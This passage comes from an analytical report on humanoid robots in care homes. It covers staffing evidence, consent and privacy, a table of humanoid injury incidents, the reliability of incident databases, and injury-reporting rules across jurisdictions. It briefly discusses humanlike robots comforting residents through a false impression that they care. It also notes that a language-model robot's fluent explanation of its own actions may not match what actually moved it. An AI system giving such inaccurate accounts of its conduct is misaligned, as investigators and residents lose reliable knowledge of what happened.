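| Homes | 857, in 2017 | 265, in 2020 and 2022 |
| Comparison | Homes in prefectures with larger and smaller subsidies | The same homes as their use of robots changed |
| Care workers | About 28% more in homes with any robot | About 0.3% more for every 10% more robots |
| Keeping staff | Fewer homes called it a problem | Fewer employees left |
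| Quality of care | No direct measure | Less use of restraints and fewer pressure ulcers, but more falls with mobility robots |

The 28% is hard to take literally. It amounts to about 12 extra care workers in an average home, yet the robots were cheap enough that a typical subsidy covered half the price, up to ¥100,000. A direct comparison gave a difference in staffing of only 3% to 8%. The subsidy method in effect divides a difference in staffing by a difference in robot use, so a small error in the staffing difference can become a large error in the result. For example, if a prefecture's subsidy gave robots to an extra 10% of homes and average staffing was 2.8% higher, the method would estimate that robots increased staffing by 28% in each of those homes.

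All of the increase was among "non-regular" employees, who often work part-time. The survey did not record hours, so two part-time workers may have replaced one full-time worker. The finding that robots did not obviously put care workers out of work is more credible than the exact percentage. The 2025 figures are also more useful to a manager considering buying equipment. Doubling the number of monitoring robots, from an average of 7.7, was associated with about 1.2 more caregivers or nurses.

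The results for quality of care are encouraging where robots monitor residents. ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024), another think tank's summary of the research, reports 26% fewer pressure ulcers and 7% fewer night-time accidents (residents' falls). A plausible explanation is that staff who know when a resident is getting up can reach her sooner and have less reason to restrain her. But Eggleston and Iizuka themselves called the earlier results correlational in 2026. A home that improves its management, for example, may both buy sensors and turn bedridden residents more often.

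Homes that used more mobility robots had more falls, and this finding matters most for a humanoid that helps people stand. The researchers suggest that frail residents can get into difficulty when they use new equipment to move around more. Homes whose residents already fell often may also have been more likely to buy such equipment. Neither explanation justifies leaving a resident alone with a robot that helps her out of a chair.

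Eggleston and colleagues cite a government survey in which 32% of workers who had used monitoring robots said they made fewer visits to residents' rooms. Fewer visits may let some residents sleep undisturbed but leave others lonelier at night.

### Robots with a human shape

In one of the more informative field studies of a human-shaped robot, a British care home spent three months using Pepper, which is child-sized and has a head and arms on a wheeled base. According to Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, Pepper ran for about an hour a day, mostly with one resident at a time. It worked best when staff could easily adapt its activities, while unreliability and lack of time hindered its use. In follow-up work at several homes, staff received a simple mobile app for changing the robot's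 content and relied less on technicians.

Pepper talks to residents and entertains them, so the study is poor evidence about a robot that carries hot soup or supports someone's weight. *Humanoid Robot RHP Friends* (2024) is more relevant because it describes a humanoid that performs some nursing tasks by itself and others under remote control, but this is a research system, not a service in daily use. In Charm Care's trial in Japan, the two-legged robot has completed patrols, which don't require it to touch residents. For other homes to learn from the trial, Charm Care would need to publish the number of robots, the hours they worked, how many staff stood by, and every fall and rescue.

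*From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo, 2027) reviewed 93 systems for monitoring and supporting patients at a distance. Sixteen included a robot, and none of those was in sustained use. Nine of the 16 proposed or carried out an action instead of only alerting or advising a person, compared with 13 of the 77 systems without robots. The four systems in sustained use all left decisions about care to people.

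Most of the 93 papers reported some form of governance, such as human approval or a means of overriding the system. In the other 24, the reviewers found none or could not tell. A paper could be counted as reporting governance if it described a single mechanism, and a description doesn't show that the mechanism works. The review also excludes robots that are not part of a monitoring or remote-care system, so it doesn't show how well care-home robots in general are governed.

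### What goes wrong, and what to count

Many of the failures that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues describe are mundane. Robots mishear older people who speak hesitantly, especially with a television on. Other problems arise when someone moves a chair or a walking frame hides part of a person from the camera. Robots also miss their charging docks or lose their network connection. Long trials suggest that people use a robot with a few simple, reliable functions for longer than one with many functions that often needs help.

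False alarms also wear staff down. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), a review of earlier literature, quotes a care provider that was among the first in its region to use autonomous systems: "We had too many false alarms." The review also repeats a 2007 news report that residents of a Japanese care home liked ifbot, a talking robot, for about a month and then lost interest.

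Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues therefore want care homes to measure much more than accuracy. The table applies their main proposals to the care-home humanoid.

| Measure | What the home would count |
|---|---|
| Near misses | Times the robot almost hit a walking frame, spilled a hot drink or lost its balance near someone |
| False alarms per resident per day | Times it called staff to a fall that had not happened |
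| Time to recover | Minutes between the robot stopping in a corridor and returning to work |
| Change in staff workload | Time saved on deliveries, minus time spent loading, cleaning and rescuing the robot |
| Pauses, mutes and refusals | Times residents silenced the robot or sent it away |
| Use over several weeks | Minutes of use per day, and the share of residents who still take part |

These are proposals, and no field study has yet shown which of them best predicts injuries. They still matter because false alarms take staff time away from care. In a home with 30 residents, one false alarm per resident every two days means 15 a day. If each takes a care worker five minutes, the home loses 75 minutes of care a day.

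Recovery time has a similar effect. Engineers calculate the share of time for which a machine is available as:

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + time to recover)

A robot that fails every 20 hours and needs two hours to recover is available about 91% of the time. If a care worker can restart it in ten minutes, availability rises to over 99%, although the robot fails just as often. A humanoid that has fallen in a corridor is harder to restart, because somebody must first lift perhaps 66 kilograms.

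Near misses are probably the most useful measure for a small home, since serious injuries may be too rare there to show a pattern. But a care worker in a hurry will not fill in a long form because a robot stopped too close to someone, so the home needs a button or a one-line entry for recording near misses.

### What people say they want

Hexagon, a company that makes measuring technology, commissioned the largest recent poll. It covered 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China, Japan, Germany and the United States, in October and November 2025. According to Hexagon's *People want robots in warehouses and factories not hospitals or schools* (2026), 71% wanted a human to care for the sick, elderly or children, and only 12% would choose a robot, the lowest share for any task in the survey. Some 45% felt comfortable with robots in hospitals and clinics, compared with 63% for factories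 and warehouses.

British adults were more reluctant. CXM's *UK Workers Want Robots in the Workplace for Heavy Lifting, Not Caregiving* reported that only 5% chose a robot for caregiving and 34% were comfortable with robots in hospitals.

The poll's wording matters because respondents had to choose between a human and a robot, and a single question covered looking after a child and looking after an 85-year-old. For carrying and delivering things, 54% preferred a robot. A robot that brings lunch to a resident could count as either care or delivery. Blay Whitby, an ethicist whom Hexagon quotes, points out that most people reject the idea of care by a robot but welcome technology that helps them stay independent at home.

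Some of the other 55% in the hospital figure may have had no firm view rather than an objection. Hexagon's definition of a robot covered machines of any shape. When the poll asked about appearance, 28% preferred machine-like robots and 22% human-like ones, so about half chose neither. Hexagon also has a commercial interest, and its technology chief concluded that the path to adoption "runs through industry", where the company's products already operate.

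Care-home managers are keener on robots than the public is. Imtiaz and Khan (2024, *Perceptions of Humanoid Robots in Caregiving*) surveyed 269 nursing-home executives and found them eager to explore robots that could improve care, although their views on humanoids varied. In January 2020, Eggleston and colleagues asked more than 700 Japanese managers whether robots helped care workers. Over 85% agreed that robots for moving residents reduced physical strain, and 72% agreed that monitoring robots relieved mental stress. However, managers do less of the lifting than care workers, so their answers cannot replace those of the workers themselves.

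Staff and relatives tend to accept robots for some care tasks more than others. In research that Eggleston and colleagues cite, nursing staff were fairly open to robots for heavy or indirect work but worried about robots taking over bathing, feeding and companionship. Relatives and other unpaid carers in Hungary most valued help with movement, daily tasks and emergency calls, and were more hesitant about feeding and personal care. This suggests that delivering trays would meet the least resistance. Reactions to help with standing are harder to predict, because it involves both heavy work and close physical contact.

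Less evidence comes from the residents themselves. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* cites German-language research from 2011 in which older people were very critical of care robots and assumed that a home using them was short of nurses. Robots have changed greatly since then, but older people may still suspect a shortage. A home can address that suspicion by publishing its staffing levels before and after the robot arrives.

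### Privacy and consent

A humanoid brings cameras and microphones into the room where a resident sleeps and undresses. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues report that older people generally value fall detection and check-in calls but resist constant recording. Older people feel more comfortable if a light shows when the microphone is on, the system keeps recordings only briefly, and they can review and delete them. The researchers recommend processing images on the robot where possible, storing short summaries instead of video, and providing a one-touch pause control.

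A pause control suits a smart speaker better than a humanoid. Muting a speaker has no side effects, but a moving robot may need its cameras to avoid walking into the resident. A humanoid may therefore have to leave the room when someone presses pause, or else navigate with less revealing sensors, such as laser scanners, which measure distance but do not show a face.

Residents' interests can also conflict with those of their families. A daughter may want more monitoring than her mother does. If the mother can decide for herself, her choice should prevail. In a shared room, the video will also show a roommate who has not agreed to be recorded, so the safest rule is that the robot records nothing there unless both residents agree.

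Consent is harder to establish when a resident has dementia. A signature on the day she moves in is not enough, because she may welcome the robot in the morning and be frightened of it by evening. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend checking consent repeatedly, in plain language and in a way that suits the person's capacity. For example, a care worker could ask one short question before each session and treat a turned head or a pushed-away arm as a refusal, even if a relative has signed a form.

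The three tasks differ in how easily a resident can change her mind. She can wave away a tray or ignore a reminder, but if she becomes frightened when the robot is halfway through helping her out of her chair, it cannot safely let go. Staff therefore need to be sure beforehand that she agrees, and stay close enough to take over.

### Does a humanlike carer deceive?

Critics of humanlike care robots argue that the robots comfort people by deceiving them. A lonely resident takes comfort from a robot because it seems to care about her. It does not care, so her comfort rests on a false belief that the robot's designers and buyers encouraged. The objection is strongest when she has dementia and may be unable to tell that the belief is false.

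Defenders reply that people can enjoy a robot while knowing what it is, just as readers cry over characters they know are fictional. They can also cite trials, reported by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, which suggest that PARO, a robotic seal, can reduce agitation and improve mood in people with dementia when staff use it in planned sessions. But PARO looks like an animal, so its success doesn't support giving robots a human face. The same researchers advise against imitating humans and write that simple, friendly shapes are more acceptable.

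The shortage of carers provides another defence. Japan may lack 570,000 care workers by 2040, according to official projections cited by Eggleston and colleagues. Germany may lack up to 700,000 nursing staff by 2049, according to *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026). Without a robot, some residents may have no company. The shortage is a good reason to use robots, but a weaker reason to make them pretend to have feelings.

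Deception does the most harm when it changes what a resident relies on. A resident loses little by believing that a robotic seal enjoys her attention, but if she believes that a humanoid would notice that she was ill, she may not call a nurse. None of the care-home robot's three tasks requires it to tell her that it has missed her. A manufacturer can therefore leave out displays of emotion and keep the arms and hands that make the robot useful. China's draft limits on emotional design point in roughly the same direction.

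Attachment to a robot can cause trouble even when nobody has deceived the resident. ElliQ, a tabletop companion for older people, has reportedly reduced loneliness, but a person who benefits from a companion can also miss it when a pilot project ends or an update changes its voice. Before a trial starts, the care home should decide what it will tell residents when the robot leaves and who will spend time with those who have come to depend on it.

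Robots can support or harm a resident's dignity, which is a separate question from honesty. A sensor that spares a resident from physical restraint does more for her dignity than a polite voice does. Some residents might prefer a machine to a stranger for help with the toilet, and others would find a machine's help humiliating, so the home has to ask each of them.

### From wheeled robots to a walking humanoid

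Hospitals' experience of organising robot deliveries should apply to humanoids too, because staff will have to load the robot, clear its route and free it when it gets stuck, whatever its shape. But Moxi moves on wheels, so its delivery record, however long, provides almost no evidence about falls, the main physical hazard of a two-legged robot.

Findings about reminders are the most transferable to humanoid robots, since reminders depend mainly on speech, timetables and correct identification. But residents may trust a humanoid robot more than a tablet, so a tablet trial could underestimate how many would follow a wrong reminder.

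Help with standing has the weakest support. Care workers wear some of the transfer aids used in Japanese homes, so a trained person is present and feels the resident's weight. Earlier Japanese robots such as RIBA and ROBEAR lifted patients with humanlike arms. *Humanoid Robot RHP Friends* explains that they were large, heavy and expensive because they needed powerful motors and a wide base to avoid tipping over. A slim walking robot attempts similar work without a wide base.

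The evidence is also limited by its age. The Japanese surveys ended in 2022 and mostly covered single-function machines, whereas an update can give a humanoid a new task that its earlier record does not cover.

Care homes could soon have a better comparison of wheeled and walking robots. Diligent plans to bring Moxi into homes for older people, and The Robot Report describes a new version that hospitals can install without changing their buildings. A home that tried both types of robot on the same corridor with the same trays could compare near misses and rescues per 100 hours of work. A buyer would learn more about the drawbacks of legs from that trial than from another million hospital deliveries.

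## Recorded injuries and the duty to report them

Until somebody runs such a trial, most of the evidence on how humanoids hurt people comes from press reports and phone videos. Since February 2025, these have described at least seven events in which a robot injured someone or knocked them down. None happened in a hospital or care home, but few humanoids work in care. The real number could be higher because the law often doesn't require anyone to report a minor injury.

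### Cases since February 2025

In the best-documented injury, a Unitree humanoid kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during her kindergarten's visit to the science museum in Xiangyang, in central China. 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿* (2026) dates the incident to 12 November 2025, when staff were rehearsing a show that had not yet opened, though some accounts place it in August 2026, when it became widely known. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance, according to 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026). The operator, posted to the museum by a technology company, was still at a training and rehearsal stage. The girl's family repeatedly asked for proof of the operator's training and received none.

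The other cases are less well documented. Yicai's *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (2026) retells press accounts of an injury in Linyi. *Incident 1536* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, lists five articles on a kick in Urumqi. Landymore's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* describes a clip from social media, and 快科技's *一人形机器人直播测试出意外* (2026) describes a livestream from Colombia. Kronen Zeitung's *Sexueller Übergriff mit Roboter schockiert Köln* (2026) relies on a police statement for its account of an alleged assault in Cologne.

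| Date and place | Robot and control | Harm | Cause | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025, festival in Tianjin, China | Unitree H1, control not established | None reported | Disputed: a malfunction or a stumble | The video spread widely |
| 12 November 2025, museum in Xiangyang, China | Unitree humanoid with an operator | A girl of five lost four teeth and needed three stitches | The operator misjudged the distance, according to the museum | Settlement in August 2026 on undisclosed terms. Shows continue |
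| December 2025 (date of reports), test in China | Unitree G1 copying a man's movements | A painful kick to the man's groin | Accounts differ | None reported |
| February 2026 (date of video), show in China | Unitree G1, apparently with an operator | A bleeding nose, possibly broken | Not established. The robot thrashed after falling | None reported |
| February 2026, shopping centre in Chengdu, China | Humanoid about 1.6 metres tall on a preset path | Bruising to an older spectator | The robot left its path for unknown reasons | None reported |
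| March 2026, shopping centre in Linyi, China | One of four humanoids in a martial-arts show | A boy hurt by the robot's leg | The boy crossed a cordon, and the robot did not stop in time | None reported |
| 1 June 2026, amusement park in Urumqi, China | Probably a Unitree G1, control not established | A kick to a boy's abdomen, without serious harm according to his mother | Not established | None reported |
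| September 2026 (date of report), electronics shop in Russia | Humanoid, control not established | No injury described | The robot kicked and punched after a push | Staff restrained it and switched it off |
| 8 October 2026, livestream in Medellín, Colombia | Model uncertain, preset dance | The host fell but was not seriously hurt | The robot did not detect him | It later broke a glass cabinet and fell over |
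| Night of 10–11 October 2026, street in Cologne, Germany | Robot about 1.2 metres tall. Police are checking for remote control | Alleged sexual touching of a girl of 16 | Under investigation | Police seized the robot and two phones |
| November 2026, hospital in Nanjing, China | Humanoid guide | Frightened visitors, no physical injury | Its appearance and posture | The hospital removed it |

Even the robot's model is uncertain in the Medellín case. 快科技 identifies it as a Unitree G1 but gives its height as 1.7 metres and its price as over $100,000, whereas a G1 is about 1.3 metres tall and far cheaper. The host called it a T800, which is the name of a taller robot from EngineAI. Unitree may therefore be getting the blame for another company's robot.

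The Cologne case is different because the suspects are two young men, one of them the robot's owner. If they steered the robot deliberately, this was misuse by an owner, which a duty to report product faults would not cover.

### Shows, children and missing barriers

Five of the seven injuries happened at performances or rehearsals, and three of the people hurt were children. According to 中国新闻周刊, no hard barrier separated the robot from the public in Xiangyang, Chengdu or Urumqi. In Linyi, staff had put up a cordon and told people to keep back, but a boy climbed over it to touch the robots. The rental company admitted that its robots can't promptly stop a routine once they receive the command, so an operator who saw the boy in time might still have been unable to protect him.

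Robot shows are easy to start in China. A former rental worker told Yicai that a quick learner can operate a common model after an hour or two, and operators need no licence. By April 2026 the country had 153,000 companies connected with robot rental. Zhou Di, an engineer on the science ministry's list of experts, said many shows don't reduce the robot's force or range of movement because this would spoil the effect.

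Some operators voluntarily take more care. A manager at one amusement park told 中国新闻周刊 that the park uses four trained operators, has a safety attendant at every show and moves the crowd back before a robot makes any large movement.

The pattern partly reflects where humanoids work and who films them. Children gather at shows, where their parents film on their phones. A care-home corridor has no audience to film an incident, and staff expect older residents to fall sometimes. If a robot brushed against a resident and she lost her balance a few seconds later, staff could easily record it as an ordinary fall.

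The Nanjing guide is the only case in the table from a place of care. It had long black hair and a white medical gown, and a visitor complained online that they had nearly fainted with fright, according to ETNews's *“귀신인 줄 알고 기절할 뻔”* (2026). The harm was minor, but a resident with dementia might find it much more distressing than a healthy visitor would.

Most of these injuries have little bearing on care work, because a robot delivering meals has no need to perform a flying kick. The man with the bleeding nose is a more relevant case, because he had tried to catch the falling robot, and a care worker would probably do the same if one toppled towards a resident. Landymore quotes Eren Chen, who shared the video, as blaming software that trains the robot to get up no matter what. Chen says he works for Booster Robotics, a competitor, so his explanation needs checking, but other videos show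 fallen G1s thrashing about.

A maker can deal with this hazard fairly simply by having a care robot cut its own power once it is on the floor and stay there until a member of staff restarts it. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* describes a test in China in which engineers could stop a flailing robot only by shutting off its power completely. Doing this is dangerous while a robot is standing, because it can fall, but that risk is gone once the robot is on the floor.

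Several other failures injured nobody. An XPeng robot fell on stage in Shenzhen, according to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns*, which also covers the Chengdu case. In August 2026, robots preparing for two events in Beijing ran into barriers, which stopped them, and one broke at the waist (OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026)). In October, Unitree's new H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed side flip in Hangzhou, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). A whistleblower at Figure alleged that one of its robots had punched a gash in a steel refrigerator door, narrowly missing an employee.

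Robots that cannot topple also hurt people. People's Daily's *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (2026) describes a delivery robot that knocked down a running child in a Chaozhou restaurant in 2024 and cut the child's brow. In June 2026, a robot dog reportedly controlled by another child injured a two-year-old's forehead in Wuhan. A care home that chooses a wheeled robot still needs it to detect somebody small, low down and moving unpredictably.

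### How reliable the records are

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news articles about AI. Software summarises each event and classifies each article as describing an "incident" (harm occurred), a "hazard" (harm could have occurred) or background information.

Incident records can be misleading. OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* describes the Tianjin robot as attacking a person who held out a hand. The entry lists physical injury as a type of harm, although according to its own explanation nobody reported one. Robotics researchers writing in AlterNet note that people disagreed about whether the robot attacked or tripped, and that such machines often work by remote control. The word "attack" suggests a motive, which a stumbling robot does not have. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics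 Store* (2026) also uses the word for a robot that somebody had pushed, although it acknowledges that a person may have been controlling the robot.

The kick in December 2025 produced more confusion. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* gathers 21 articles. The software classified 16 as an incident, one as a hazard and four as background, although the hazard article has almost the same headline as one of the incident articles. One account attributes the kick to a technical delay between the man's movement and the robot's, and another attributes it to faulty distance measurement, which would need a different fix.

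Injury records can also be misleading about when an injury happened. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* omits that the Xiangyang kick happened nine months before the news coverage. Anyone counting injuries by article date would find a false increase in August 2026.

Human editors at the AI Incident Database are more cautious. In their Urumqi entry, they describe the robot as "likely" a G1 and state that nobody has established the cause. But the entry still depends on press coverage, and one of its five articles is mainly about insurance. The database has 27 reports on a security robot that ran over a child in a shopping centre in 2016, a difference that reflects public interest rather than how badly each child was hurt.

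The Machine Record, a newer register, has stricter rules. Its *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* explains that a case based on news needs two independent sources, while one document from a regulator or court is enough. Companies can publish a reply. The case is a 2019 factory injury taken from the American workplace safety agency, whose record gives the time of day, the task and the injury. That record exists because the agency investigates serious accidents at work, and there may be no comparable record for a child injured at a robot show.

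None of these databases can establish a cause that nobody has investigated. In the Xiangyang case, "the operator misjudged the distance" does not explain why the robot could kick at full force with a child in range. Blaming the operator can leave out other causes. At a technology fair in Shenzhen in 2016, a robot broke a glass stand and the glass cut a visitor's ankle. The organisers blamed an employee who had pressed "forward" instead of "back". According to People's Daily, the maker added that an open face cover had switched off the obstacle sensors and that the employee was slow to press stop. A better interlock could have prevented the accident even though the employee pressed the wrong button.

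After a road accident in China, the traffic police issue a finding on who was responsible. Luo Sikai, a lawyer Yicai interviewed, points out that robot accidents usually have no such neutral investigator. The companies also hold the operating logs, and a bystander's video of a kick does not show the command that caused it.

### Why nobody can calculate an injury rate

A care home that wants to compare humanoids with other equipment needs a rate:

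injury rate = number of injuries / hours of use

The number of injuries is uncertain, and the robots' operating hours are mostly unknown. Agility has published total hours for its warehouse robots, but no comparable figure exists for humanoids at shows or in care. Shipments are a poor substitute for operating hours, because one robot may perform every day while another sits unused in a laboratory.

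The injury rate is very uncertain. The table lists five people whom robots injured or knocked down in 2026. Suppose 10,000 humanoids worked in public that year. If each worked 1,000 hours, the rate would be 0.5 injuries per million hours. If each worked only 100 hours and the press reported one injury in 20, the rate would be 100 per million hours, which is 200 times as high. Nothing in the public record rules out either figure.

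The lack of known injuries in care is equally hard to interpret. If humanoids had worked 10,000 hours among residents without injuring anyone, this would show only that the injury rate is below about one per 3,300 hours, with 95% confidence. A robot on duty for ten hours a day works 3,300 hours in 11 months.

### What manufacturers must report in the European Union

Regulators could collect better injury data than journalists, but only if someone is required to report to them. The EU's most developed reporting system is in the Medical Device Regulation. Manufacturers must report any incident that led, or might have led, to death or a serious deterioration in anyone's health, generally within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. If they are unsure whether an incident qualifies,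 they must report it anyway. Manufacturers must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents if it could change the device's balance of benefits and risks.

The words "might have led" cover some near misses. An incident in which a robot let go of a resident halfway out of her chair could be reportable even if she landed safely on the cushion. But all of this applies only if the manufacturer has declared a medical purpose for the robot.

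Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report harm to the national market surveillance authority within 15 days, or within ten after a death. The duty covers only harm that actually occurred. For medical devices, it covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers injuries. It will not apply to safety systems in machinery until the Commission issues a delegated act, due by August 2028.

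Until then, the Machinery Regulation governs a tray-carrying humanoid sold for care homes. The manufacturer must inform the authorities immediately if it has reason to believe that a machine fails the requirements and endangers people, but it does not have to report every accident. The manufacturer therefore decides whether a collision revealed a defect or was bad luck. No one has to send the Commission a complete set of the accident data it should consider when deciding which machines must be assessed by a notified body.

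The General Product Safety Regulation partly fills the gap for products that consumers use. A manufacturer must notify the authorities "without undue delay" after learning of an accident in which its product caused death or serious harm to health, even if the harm was temporary. This duty clearly covers a humanoid sold to families. It may not cover one that staff operate in a care home, because the resident arguably does not "use" the robot.

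Cybersecurity law requires much faster reporting. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duties took effect in September 2026, a manufacturer has 24 hours to give a first warning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. Machinery law sets no deadline in hours or days for reporting that a robot broke a resident's hip because of an ordinary software fault.

### What companies must report in the United States

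The FDA requires medical device manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries within 30 days. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. They must report some events that call for urgent action within five working days.

The same rules separately require nursing homes to report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer, within ten working days. A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. Assisted-living homes that provide no nursing may not be covered.

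For consumer products, a company may have to report a hazard before anyone is hurt. Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours when they have information suggesting that a defect could create a substantial hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury. They can normally take up to ten working days to investigate first. The Commission generally keeps these reports confidential until it acts, so other buyers may not learn of the hazard for months.

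Employers must report a worker's death to the workplace safety agency within eight hours, and a worker's hospital admission within 24 hours. This requirement covers only workers, so if a falling robot put a care worker in hospital and also injured a resident, the worker's injury would appear in federal records but the resident's would not.

### What care homes must report

Care homes report harm to residents whether or not a machine was involved. Federally funded American nursing homes must report suspected neglect or abuse to the state within two hours if there is serious bodily injury, and usually within 24 hours otherwise. They must also tell the resident's doctor and representative about any accident that injures the resident and may require a doctor's attention.

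In England, a care home must notify the Care Quality Commission without delay of serious injuries, such as those that cause lasting impairment or prolonged pain. Under workplace law, it must also report to the Health and Safety Executive or the local council any work-related accident that sends a resident straight to hospital for treatment. An examination that finds nothing wrong does not count as treatment.

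Japanese care homes report accidents to the municipality. National guidance asks for a first report within about five days if a resident dies or sees a doctor and needs treatment. Charm Care's trial of a two-legged humanoid comes under this system.

Under these duties, the authorities learn that a resident was hurt, and often how. The duties are not designed to find faults in products, and a form for reporting falls may not ask for a robot's software version. Homes that bought the same model of robot could report similar falls to different offices without anyone noticing the connection.

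### One fall under each set of rules

Suppose the robot turns while carrying a tray in a corridor and its elbow knocks over an 84-year-old resident. A nurse finds a bruise, but the resident needs no treatment and walks normally the following week.

| Rules | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Does the fall count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU medical devices | Manufacturer to the national authority | 15 days, less for the gravest cases | Yes, if the robot is a medical device and a fault might have caused serious harm |
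| EU AI Act | Provider of a high-risk system to the national authority | 15 days, or 10 after a death | No, because the harm was not serious |
| EU general product safety | Manufacturer to the national authority | Without undue delay | No, for the same reason |
| EU machinery | Manufacturer to the national authority | Immediately | Only if the manufacturer concludes that the robot breaks the rules and is dangerous |
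| US medical devices, manufacturer | Manufacturer to the FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days for some urgent cases | Yes, if the robot is a medical device and the same malfunction would be likely to cause serious injury next time |
| US medical devices, nursing home | Home to the manufacturer, and to the FDA after a death | 10 working days | No |
| US consumer products | Manufacturer, importer or seller to the Consumer Product Safety Commission | 24 hours, after up to 10 working days of investigation | Perhaps, if the robot is a consumer product and the fall points to a serious defect |
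| US nursing homes | Home to the state | 2 or 24 hours | Only if somebody suspects neglect or abuse |
| English care homes | Home to the Care Quality Commission, and sometimes the workplace regulator | Without delay for the Commission | No |
| Japanese care homes | Home to the municipality | About 5 days | No, because she needed no treatment |

A tray-carrying robot normally has no medical purpose, so a European care home would probably record this fall only in its own accident book. The manufacturer might not hear of it, because the AI Act's requirement that deployers tell the provider about serious incidents no longer applies directly to a machine's safety systems.

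If one in 20 falls like this broke a bone, a system that collected reports only of serious injuries would receive its first report, on average, after 20 residents had fallen, while a system that collected reports of every fall involving a robot would receive one after the first fall.

High reporting thresholds are reasonable to argue for, because care homes already spend a great deal of time on paperwork and an authority that received a form for every bump might overlook the important ones. However, a short automatic report from the robot would avoid most of the paperwork, and officials could reserve full investigations for serious injuries and repeated faults.

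### How American regulators collect reports on automated vehicles

In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered manufacturers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes. The order applies if the automated system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies must report these crashes even if they blame the human driver or the other car.

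The first version gave companies one day to report serious crashes, and a 2025 amendment extended this to five. Serious crashes include those in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag goes off, or the vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies must also report less serious crashes of self-driving vehicles each month if the damage exceeds a threshold. The agency publishes the data.

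Under a similar order for humanoids, the manufacturer would have to report the resident's fall within five days, because the robot hit a person on foot. Nobody would first have to decide whether the robot was a medical device, whether the bruise was serious or whether the software was defective. The 30-second rule would also work for robots that a remote operator takes over at the last moment, because it would keep the company from blaming the accident on the operator alone.

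The vehicle data have weaknesses that a robot scheme should avoid. The order does not require companies to report the distance their vehicles travel, so crash rates cannot be calculated from the crash counts alone. Companies have also withheld software versions and crash descriptions as confidential. And a manufacturer whose cars send it data automatically learns of more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints, so closer monitoring can make a company look less safe.

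Police often attend serious car crashes, and insurers and repair shops keep records of lesser ones. But the only witness to a collision with a robot may be a resident with dementia, so a reporting scheme for robots depends heavily on what the robot recorded.

### What a useful report would contain

Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) proposes that robots carry a device like an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously record sensor readings and relevant internal data. The RoboTIPS research project built versions for two small robots, the e-puck and MIRO, before drafting the standard. According to the World Economic Forum (2022), such a record could show, for example, whether a robot had trouble interpreting what its user said.

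A humanoid's movement data would be cheap to store. Recording the position, target and torque of 30 joints 200 times a second, at four bytes per value, produces 72 kilobytes a second, or about 2.6 gigabytes in a ten-hour day. A memory card costing a few dollars can hold a month of this data. Video takes far more space and exposes residents' private lives, so the robot could overwrite it continuously and save only the minute around an event.

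The recorder should save data automatically whenever the robot falls, hits something harder than a set limit, receives an emergency stop or changes from one controller to another. Staff would then have to add only what the robot cannot measure. A report on the resident's fall would need:

- the time, the place, the task and the model and serial number of the robot
- the version of every model, balance controller and safety setting, with the date of the last update
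- who or what was in control for the 30 seconds before the fall: a preset routine, the robot's own software or a remote operator
- the joint, force and balance data, the commands the robot received and the objects it detected
- the resident's injury on the day and a week later
- the hours this robot, and all robots with the same software, had worked since the last update
- the number of near misses in the same period

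Care homes should also report their robots' operating hours and near misses every month, because a home with no accidents would otherwise never report them. If 200 robots each worked 300 hours a month, or 60,000 hours in total, a rise from 12 near misses in the month before an update to 36 in the month after would be a clear warning, even if nobody had been hurt.

A robot with a language model can fluently explain why it turned left, but the explanation may not match the signals that moved its joints. Investigators should treat the explanation as a clue and rely on the recorded data. The recorder's clock also has to agree with the care home's cameras and nurse-call system, since a two-second difference could reverse the apparent order of a push and a fall.

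Manufacturers have legitimate reasons to protect their software, and residents have a right to privacy. A regulator could therefore receive the full file on each injury and publish only the model, software version, control mode, type of harm and hours of use. Other care homes need little more than that to decide whether to stop using their own robot in corridors.

Even without a law, a care home can require in the purchase contract that the robot keep such a record, that the manufacturer hand over a readable copy within a few days of any fall, and that the manufacturer tell every customer when another home reports the same fault. A home that asks before signing will probably get better terms than the Xiangyang family, who had to ask for the training records after the injury.

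## Who pays when a humanoid robot hurts someone

A resident injured by a robot can seek compensation in two main ways. In a fault claim, she must show that somebody was careless, for example that a nurse left her alone with the robot against the instructions. In a product liability claim, she must show that the robot was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the manufacturer was careless. She can usually bring both claims at once, against different defendants.

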